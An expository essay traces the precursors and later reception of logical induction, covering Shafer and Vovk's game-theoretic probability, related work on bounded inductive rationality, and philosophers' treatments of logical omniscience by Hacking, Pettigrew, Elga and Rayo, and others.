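People tested probabilities by betting against them long before logical induction appeared in 2016. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built the theory of game-theoretic probability on this idea in a 2001 book. According to *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025), understanding an event in this theory requires both its probability and "a strategy to test it, to bet against it".

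*A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026) describes a simple version of the game. A player called Skeptic starts with one unit of money and bets against stated probabilities, while a player called Reality chooses the outcomes. Skeptic has a strategy that makes unlimited money unless the long-run frequencies match the stated probabilities. For example, if the stated probability of heads is 1/2 but a coin lands heads 60% of the time, Skeptic can bet so that each head multiplies the money by 1.2 and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. After 600 heads and 400 tails, one dollar would become about $556 million. In logical induction, the traders take Skeptic's role and the deductive process takes Reality's.

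In 2005 Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer also published a precursor to the way a logical inductor finds its prices, which they called "defensive forecasting". The forecaster knows Skeptic's betting rule before naming a probability p. Let S(p) be the number of shares Skeptic would buy at price p. If S is continuous and equals zero at some p, the forecaster names that p. Otherwise S is always positive, and the forecaster names 1, or always negative, and the forecaster names 0. Skeptic's profit is S(p) · (1 − p) if the event happens and −S(p) · p if it doesn't, so Skeptic never gains. The fixed-point argument for logical inductors is the same when there is only one sentence to price.

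A commenter on an alignment forum suggested mentioning defensive forecasting as a historical precursor to logical induction. The related-work section of the 2016 paper doesn't mention it. Garrabrant and colleagues instead credit Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used a prediction market as a learning algorithm in 2012, and say that their method "bears heavy resemblance" to that work. They added a way to handle every sentence of a formal language at once, including sentences about the market's prices and sentences that nobody will ever settle. In the basic defensive forecasting game, by contrast, the forecaster learns each outcome before the next round.

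To handle unsettled sentences, the criterion values shares by the worlds that the deductive process has not yet ruled out. One odd consequence is that a sequence of perfectly accurate prices is not a logical inductor. With such prices, a false sentence would cost nothing from the first day, even if the deductive process would not refute it until long afterwards. On day n, a trader could take, for free, n shares of a false sentence that had not yet been refuted. The shares would be worth n dollars in some world still open, and the trader could never lose money, so by the paper's definition the trader exploits the prices.

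One alignment researcher found a related result troubling, because it meant that a logical inductor's own limiting prices fail the criterion. Another found it "puzzling but far from damning". This second researcher thought the real mistake was defining the criterion for one deductive process at a time, because someone who knew in advance what that process would prove could tailor prices to it, whereas the interesting methods work for any process. The second researcher also recalled an unpublished proof, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, that a weaker criterion, which allows constant prices, becomes equivalent to the original when both must hold for every process.

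An unpublished proof reported from memory is weak evidence, but the main theorem doesn't depend on it. The 2016 algorithm already accepts any deductive process as input and satisfies the logical induction criterion for each one. The objection concerns the definition of a logical inductor.

### Later technical work

The closest technical successor, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, TARK 2023), deals with choices rather than credences. Its agent faces a series of decisions, and each time picks an option and estimates its reward. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. Roughly, the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that continues to promise more than the agent's own estimate, and must follow the hypotheses whose recommendations yield the promised rewards.

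More exactly, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. It may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if, over the rounds that tested the hypothesis, the total reward minus the total it promised falls without limit.

In one of their examples, each round offers a choice between a sure payment x and a ticket that pays a remote binary digit of π, 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises x. This promise is always met, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average, and this hypothesis's record improves by about 0.01 per test. The agent can't keep rejecting it, or similar hypotheses that promise amounts still closer to 0.5. Since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn at least the larger of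 x and 0.5 on average, which it can do only by nearly always taking the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above it.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. On day n, hypothesis number i might also get an allowance of 1/(n · i²). Each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so the agent never stops testing a hypothesis that keeps bidding more than the agent's own estimate. The total allowance across all hypotheses still shrinks toward zero from day to day.

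The auction needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves, far less than the 2016 algorithm needs. But it solves a different problem and doesn't produce coherent credences. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to bet at on a single conjecture such as Goldbach's.

Demski, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe their work as partly inspired by logical induction, but they don't build on its theorems. An agent that simply maximised expected reward using a logical inductor's credences would need sensible credences about what would happen if it chose an option it doesn't choose, and the 2016 theory doesn't supply them. Their work isn't a fully independent follow-up, because Demski worked at MIRI and had co-written "Inductive Coherence", although Oesterheld and Conitzer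 were at Carnegie Mellon University. The acknowledgements of both TARK papers include Eisenstat and Nisan Stiennon.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), two computer scientists at the University of Warwick, called logical induction the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. They restated the algorithm in their own notation, sketched why it works, and proposed an alternative. They objected that logical induction depends on a chosen formal theory but gives no reason to trust that theory, and that it doesn't extend easily beyond formal logic. They also wrote that it doesn't specify how a statement P(x) relates to "some x has property P".

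That last complaint is too strong. If the theory includes the usual axioms for "some" and "every", then "P(7) implies that some number has property P" is a theorem, so the limiting price of the general statement is at least that of P(7). But nothing guarantees that the limiting price of "some number has property P" is no higher than the evidence from individual numbers supports. No computable method that becomes coherent in the limit can always guarantee this, for the same reason that none can meet Gaifman's requirement.

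In their alternative, a share is a position in a game. The holder of a share in "some x has property P" may choose a finite set of numbers and swap the share for one in "at least one of these has property P". For a share in "every x has property P", the opponent chooses the set. The game continues until a computation can settle the remaining statement.

Checking larger and larger ranges of numbers would not work, because a false sentence can be true within every finite range. "Some number is at least as large as every number" is an example. The drawback of the game is that a trader no longer has a reason to bid a price up to the probability that the sentence is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh link the resulting prices to constructivism, the view that proving something exists requires showing how to find it.

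In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) revisited the older aim of finding a single computable probability function over all sentences of arithmetic. In a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed in 1982, every true sentence of arithmetic gets probability 1. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such a function, because the formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When they require probability 1 only for provable sentences, a formula can define the function but no program can compute it.

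They write in their introduction that there is "still no fully satisfying framework" for computable probabilities over arithmetic, and they don't mention logical induction there. The two results are compatible because a logical inductor's prices on each day are computable but not fully coherent, while its limiting prices are coherent and definable but not computable.

The five works in the table all refer to logical induction, but they are not a random sample, so they don't show how common each use is.

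| Work | Field | Use of logical induction | Connection to MIRI or AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* | AI safety | Identifies missing bounds as a research problem | Critch is a co-author |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | Decision and game theory | Develops a related theory of choice | Demski worked at MIRI |
| Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh | Computer science and logic | Restates it, criticises it and offers an alternative | None stated |
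| *Math for AI safety* | Mathematics | Presents it as one way to go beyond "proved" or "not proved" | AI safety is the subject |
| *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* | Learning theory | Lists it among the references | MIRI researchers helped develop reflective oracles |

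## Philosophers working on logical omniscience

Philosophers had been trying to relax logical omniscience for almost fifty years when the logical induction paper appeared. Much of their later work starts from Hacking's 1967 paper, which changed what counts as a sure loss. In the standard Dutch book argument, a sure loss is a loss in every logically possible world. For Hacking, it is a loss in every world that is "personally possible" for the bettor, roughly those that the bettor's knowledge hasn't ruled out. If a bettor hasn't computed a certain digit of π, all ten values are personally possible, although arithmetic allows only one. Selling a ticket for ten cents that pays a dollar if the digit is 7 is therefore not a sure loss, even if the digit is 7, because the bettor makes money in the personally possible worlds where it isn't.

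Critics usually complain that this excuses too much. Hacking didn't require anyone to draw any consequences from what they know, even by modus ponens (the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B"). *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* (Skipper and Bjerring, 2020) repeats Eells's 1985 objection that, on this view, people count as rational as long as they haven't noticed that their credences are incoherent, however obvious the incoherence is.

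### Credences before and after a proof

Dogramaci's *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) adds rules for reasoning to Hacking's idea. Under these rules, someone considering a statement and evidence from which they can know it must become certain of it on the basis of that evidence. They don't have to believe a statement they have no interest in, and no reason to take an interest in, even if it is a logical truth.

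Dogramaci assumes that nobody can know a remote theorem such as Fermat's Last Theorem without a proof, so it was rational to doubt the theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it. The rules don't settle how confident a mathematician should have been then. Dogramaci admits that it is hard to find conditions that a credence must meet before a person may adopt it.

In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) worked out the mathematics of Hacking's idea. At any one time, a person's credences must be a weighted average of the truth values (1 or 0) that statements have in the personally possible worlds. When the person proves something, they drop the worlds it rules out and scale up the remaining weights so they add up to 1 again. They should do more reasoning whenever they expect to gain more from it than they lose by it.

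Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B, and then proves that A implies B. The proof rules out the worlds in which A is true and B is false. Its effect depends on how much weight those worlds had, which could be anything from 0 to 0.4.

| Weight on "A true, B false" before the proof | Credence in A afterwards | Credence in B afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
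| 0.4 | 0.17 | 1 |

Pettigrew's norms permit all three outcomes. A person who already had a credence in "A but not B" would have fixed the weight in advance, but the norms would have allowed any choice in that range.

The rule about when to reason is a good answer to Savage's complaint that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, however much that cost. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10 and the person thinks all ten values are equally likely. A guess is worth $1 on average and a correct computation is worth $10, so the digit is worth computing only if doing so costs less than $9. Pettigrew concludes that a being with unlimited computing power should be logically omniscient, since reasoning costs it nothing.

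### Obvious steps and long proofs

Pettigrew leaves open how people get from premises to a conclusion. It would be irrational to be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, so one might require that credences never fall across an obvious implication. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show why this doesn't work. If A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to A₁₀₀, then the rule requires

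c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂) ≤ … ≤ c(A₁₀₀),

where c gives the person's credences. The credence in A₁₀₀ must therefore be at least as high as the credence in A₁, even if it takes a hundred-line proof to connect them. Long proofs consist of obvious steps, so a rule that covers all the obvious implications also covers the difficult ones.

Skipper and Bjerring drop the rule and instead describe what a person could infer. They allow "impossible worlds", in which a statement can be true while its consequences are not, and measure ability by the number n of inference steps a person can take. They prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps, and the person has credence x in A, then some n-step piece of reasoning would bring their credence in B to at least x.

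One weakness of this model is that reasoning cannot lower the credence in A, because it only adds consequences to the impossible worlds. Mathematicians who derive something implausible from a conjecture often take that as a reason to doubt the conjecture. Pettigrew's rule allows for this, as the table shows, and Pettigrew suggests combining the two accounts. Skipper and Bjerring's model would describe how a person arrives at a logical truth, and Pettigrew's rule how the person's credences should then change.

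Elga and Rayo's own solution represents one state of mind by several coherent sets of credences, each for different circumstances. People should act on the set for their current circumstances, and obvious logical connections have to hold only among the sentences they are attending to. One of their examples is a crossword solver who knows how to spell "dreamt" but can't think of a word that ends in "mt". Another is a long sentence that amounts to the contradiction "S, and W, but not both". In a simple version of their model, someone who hasn't yet attended to all its parts gives it a credence of at least 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of sentences they are attending to. With four sentences, that is about 6%.

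In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (2023), Bjerring and Tang object that omniscience returns within each set. Suppose someone has some premises and the general rule of modus ponens in mind, and can recognise instances of the rule. Because the set is coherent, it must respect every implication reached by repeated use of the rule, however many steps that takes. Elga and Rayo could reply that a conclusion doesn't count until the person attends to it. Bjerring and Tang find it unclear why someone already attending to all the parts of a slightly longer sentence would fail to attend to the sentence itself.

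Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that such models address the cause of the problem. In his 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, he gives the example of a chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves. The player knows the rules and every available move, so a friend who explained the threat would be telling them nothing new. Schwarz finds impossible worlds unhelpful here, because it is hard to describe the impossible position in which the losing move was safe. Splitting the mind into fragments, as Elga and Rayo do, looks more promising to him. But people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and the fragmentation models he knows of don't account for that. Schwarz thinks the central issue is how people store and retrieve information, and how this affects their choices. He isn't sure that a simple, systematic model of it exists.

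### Citations of logical induction

None of these six later works cites the logical induction paper. Elga and Rayo omit it from their list of ten works on probabilistic versions of the problem, which includes those by Dogramaci, Pettigrew, and Skipper and Bjerring. They do cite computer scientists' work, including a preprint, on how a program should choose which computations to run.

Hanti Lin's 2022 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*, doesn't list the paper in its bibliography either, though its section on idealisation would have been a natural place to cite it. Lin refers readers to Hacking for a theory that permits doubt about any logical truth, and to Simon Huttegger for an account of how reasoners with limited abilities should revise their credences over time.

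Garrabrant and colleagues do cite Hacking, as well as Daniel Garber's and Richard Jeffrey's 1983 papers on Bayesian reasoning. The seven works that omit the logical induction paper are only a small part of philosophy, but they address the same problem.

Apart from Corfield's objection in 2016, the most substantial discussion of the criterion as a guide to belief took place in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. A reader asked about logical induction in response to an essay on computational complexity and longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. The essay's author replied, "I love that work!" and called the criterion "ingenious" as a way of thinking about logical uncertainty, but was nervous about using the resulting credences to decide what to do.

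The author imagined a claim for which no polynomial-time computation could establish whether a positive probability was consistent with one's other beliefs. On the author's reading, the criterion lets people assign any credence to such a claim, including zero. People could always choose a positive credence as a precaution, but the author feared that this would direct more and more resources to less and less likely catastrophes.

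This reading is correct for one statement on one day, because the criterion doesn't restrict any finite number of prices, but it is wrong about what happens over time. The polynomial limit applies only to working out a trade, so a trader can bet today on a statement that will take far longer to decide. Provability induction therefore works however long the proofs are. A price also can't stay at zero forever unless the deductive process eventually rules the statement out.

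Another commenter objected that a person with credence zero would accept any odds and lose a lot of money when they later moved to a higher credence. The criterion permits this because a single loss is finite, so the objection doesn't resolve the author's worry about action. Someone deciding today how much to spend on preventing a particular catastrophe needs a credence today, and the criterion doesn't provide one.

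### Whether the theorem answers the philosophers' question

Garrabrant and colleagues arguably developed Hacking's proposal in 2016, although Dogramaci wrote in 2018 that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried. On day n of logical induction, the worlds that the proofs so far haven't ruled out resemble Hacking's personally possible worlds. Hacking also suggested that a Dutch book could still count against careless reasoners. Skipper and Bjerring take him to mean a Dutch book made by a bookie who knows no more than the reasoner. Eells replied that such a bookie would miss whatever the reasoner missed. The logical induction criterion avoids this objection because its traders include every polynomial-time strategy, whether or not the reasoner has thought of it.

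The criterion also restricts credences that the philosophers' norms leave open. Someone who has computed none of the digits of π in the positions given by the Ackermann function has personally possible worlds for all ten values of each digit. Pettigrew's norm for a given time therefore allows a credence of 0.9 in each digit being a 7, and Dogramaci's rules don't forbid it. But if the digits are pseudorandom, a logical inductor's prices for these claims must approach 0.1. At a price of 90 cents, a trader could repeatedly sell shares in "this digit is a 7" and would keep the 90 cents about nine times in ten.

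Logical induction also offers a way around the argument about obvious steps. On any given day, a logical inductor may give A₁ a higher price than A₂, so the chain of inequalities can fail at its first step. But suppose an efficient program lists pairs of sentences φₙ and ψₙ such that φₙ provably implies ψₙ. If the price of φₙ on day n were at least five cents above the price of ψₙ infinitely often, a trader could sell a share of φₙ, buy one of ψₙ and keep the difference. Once the deductive process had listed the implication, the trade could not lose money, because ψₙ pays whenever φₙ does. The trader could repeat this without limit by waiting for each implication to be listed before making the next trade. Any such price gap must therefore shrink towards zero, even though a logical inductor doesn't have to be omniscient on any day.

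This is less than Elga and Rayo wanted, which was a theory on which it is irrational, today, to be more confident of "sunny and windy" than of "sunny". Pettigrew's norms rule that out for anyone who has seen that "sunny and windy" implies "sunny". A logical inductor can price "sunny and windy" above "sunny" on a given day and still satisfy the logical induction criterion. Pettigrew also covers how a person's credences should change when they learn a single logical fact, while the criterion applies only to the whole infinite sequence of prices.

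Logical induction also leaves out the choice of what to think about, which matters to most of these philosophers. Dogramaci's rules depend on a person's interests, Pettigrew's on the cost of reasoning, and Elga and Rayo's on attention. In the 2016 framework, the deductive process supplies theorems in an order that the reasoner doesn't control. Elga and Rayo open with a case in which Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson has seconds to solve a hard logic problem before a bomb goes off. He could glance at a note with the answer, but standard decision theory gives him no reason to look, because it treats him as certain of the answer. A logical inductor could be unsure of the answer, which would give the note some value, but the criterion has no rule for deciding whether to look.

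Schwarz's question is further removed from logical induction. He warns against assuming that people store information as sentences, and a logical inductor assigns prices to sentences. The logical induction criterion restricts those prices, not how the reasoner stores the information behind them, so it doesn't directly conflict with his warning. For the same reason, it can't explain why a chess player who knows all the relevant facts fails to see the checkmate.

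These differences might explain why the philosophers made no use of the result, but none of them gives a reason, and they may not have come across it. The aims differed too. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on reasoners smaller than the world they reason about, presents logical induction as "an early attempt" at an analogue of Solomonoff induction that includes mathematical uncertainty. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. Dogramaci, Pettigrew, and Elga and Rayo asked what rationality requires of ordinary people. No polynomial-time program can satisfy the logical induction criterion, so it is hard to see how rationality could require people to satisfy it.

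A defender could reply that a logical inductor is an ideal to aim for. Lin describes Bayesians who defend full coherence in this way. A logical inductor is a less remote ideal than full coherence, because a program can compute its prices. The defender would still have to answer Dogramaci's argument against logical omniscience. He holds that a perfectly rational person follows every norm of rationality without fail, but that no such norm demands more memory, speed or computing power.
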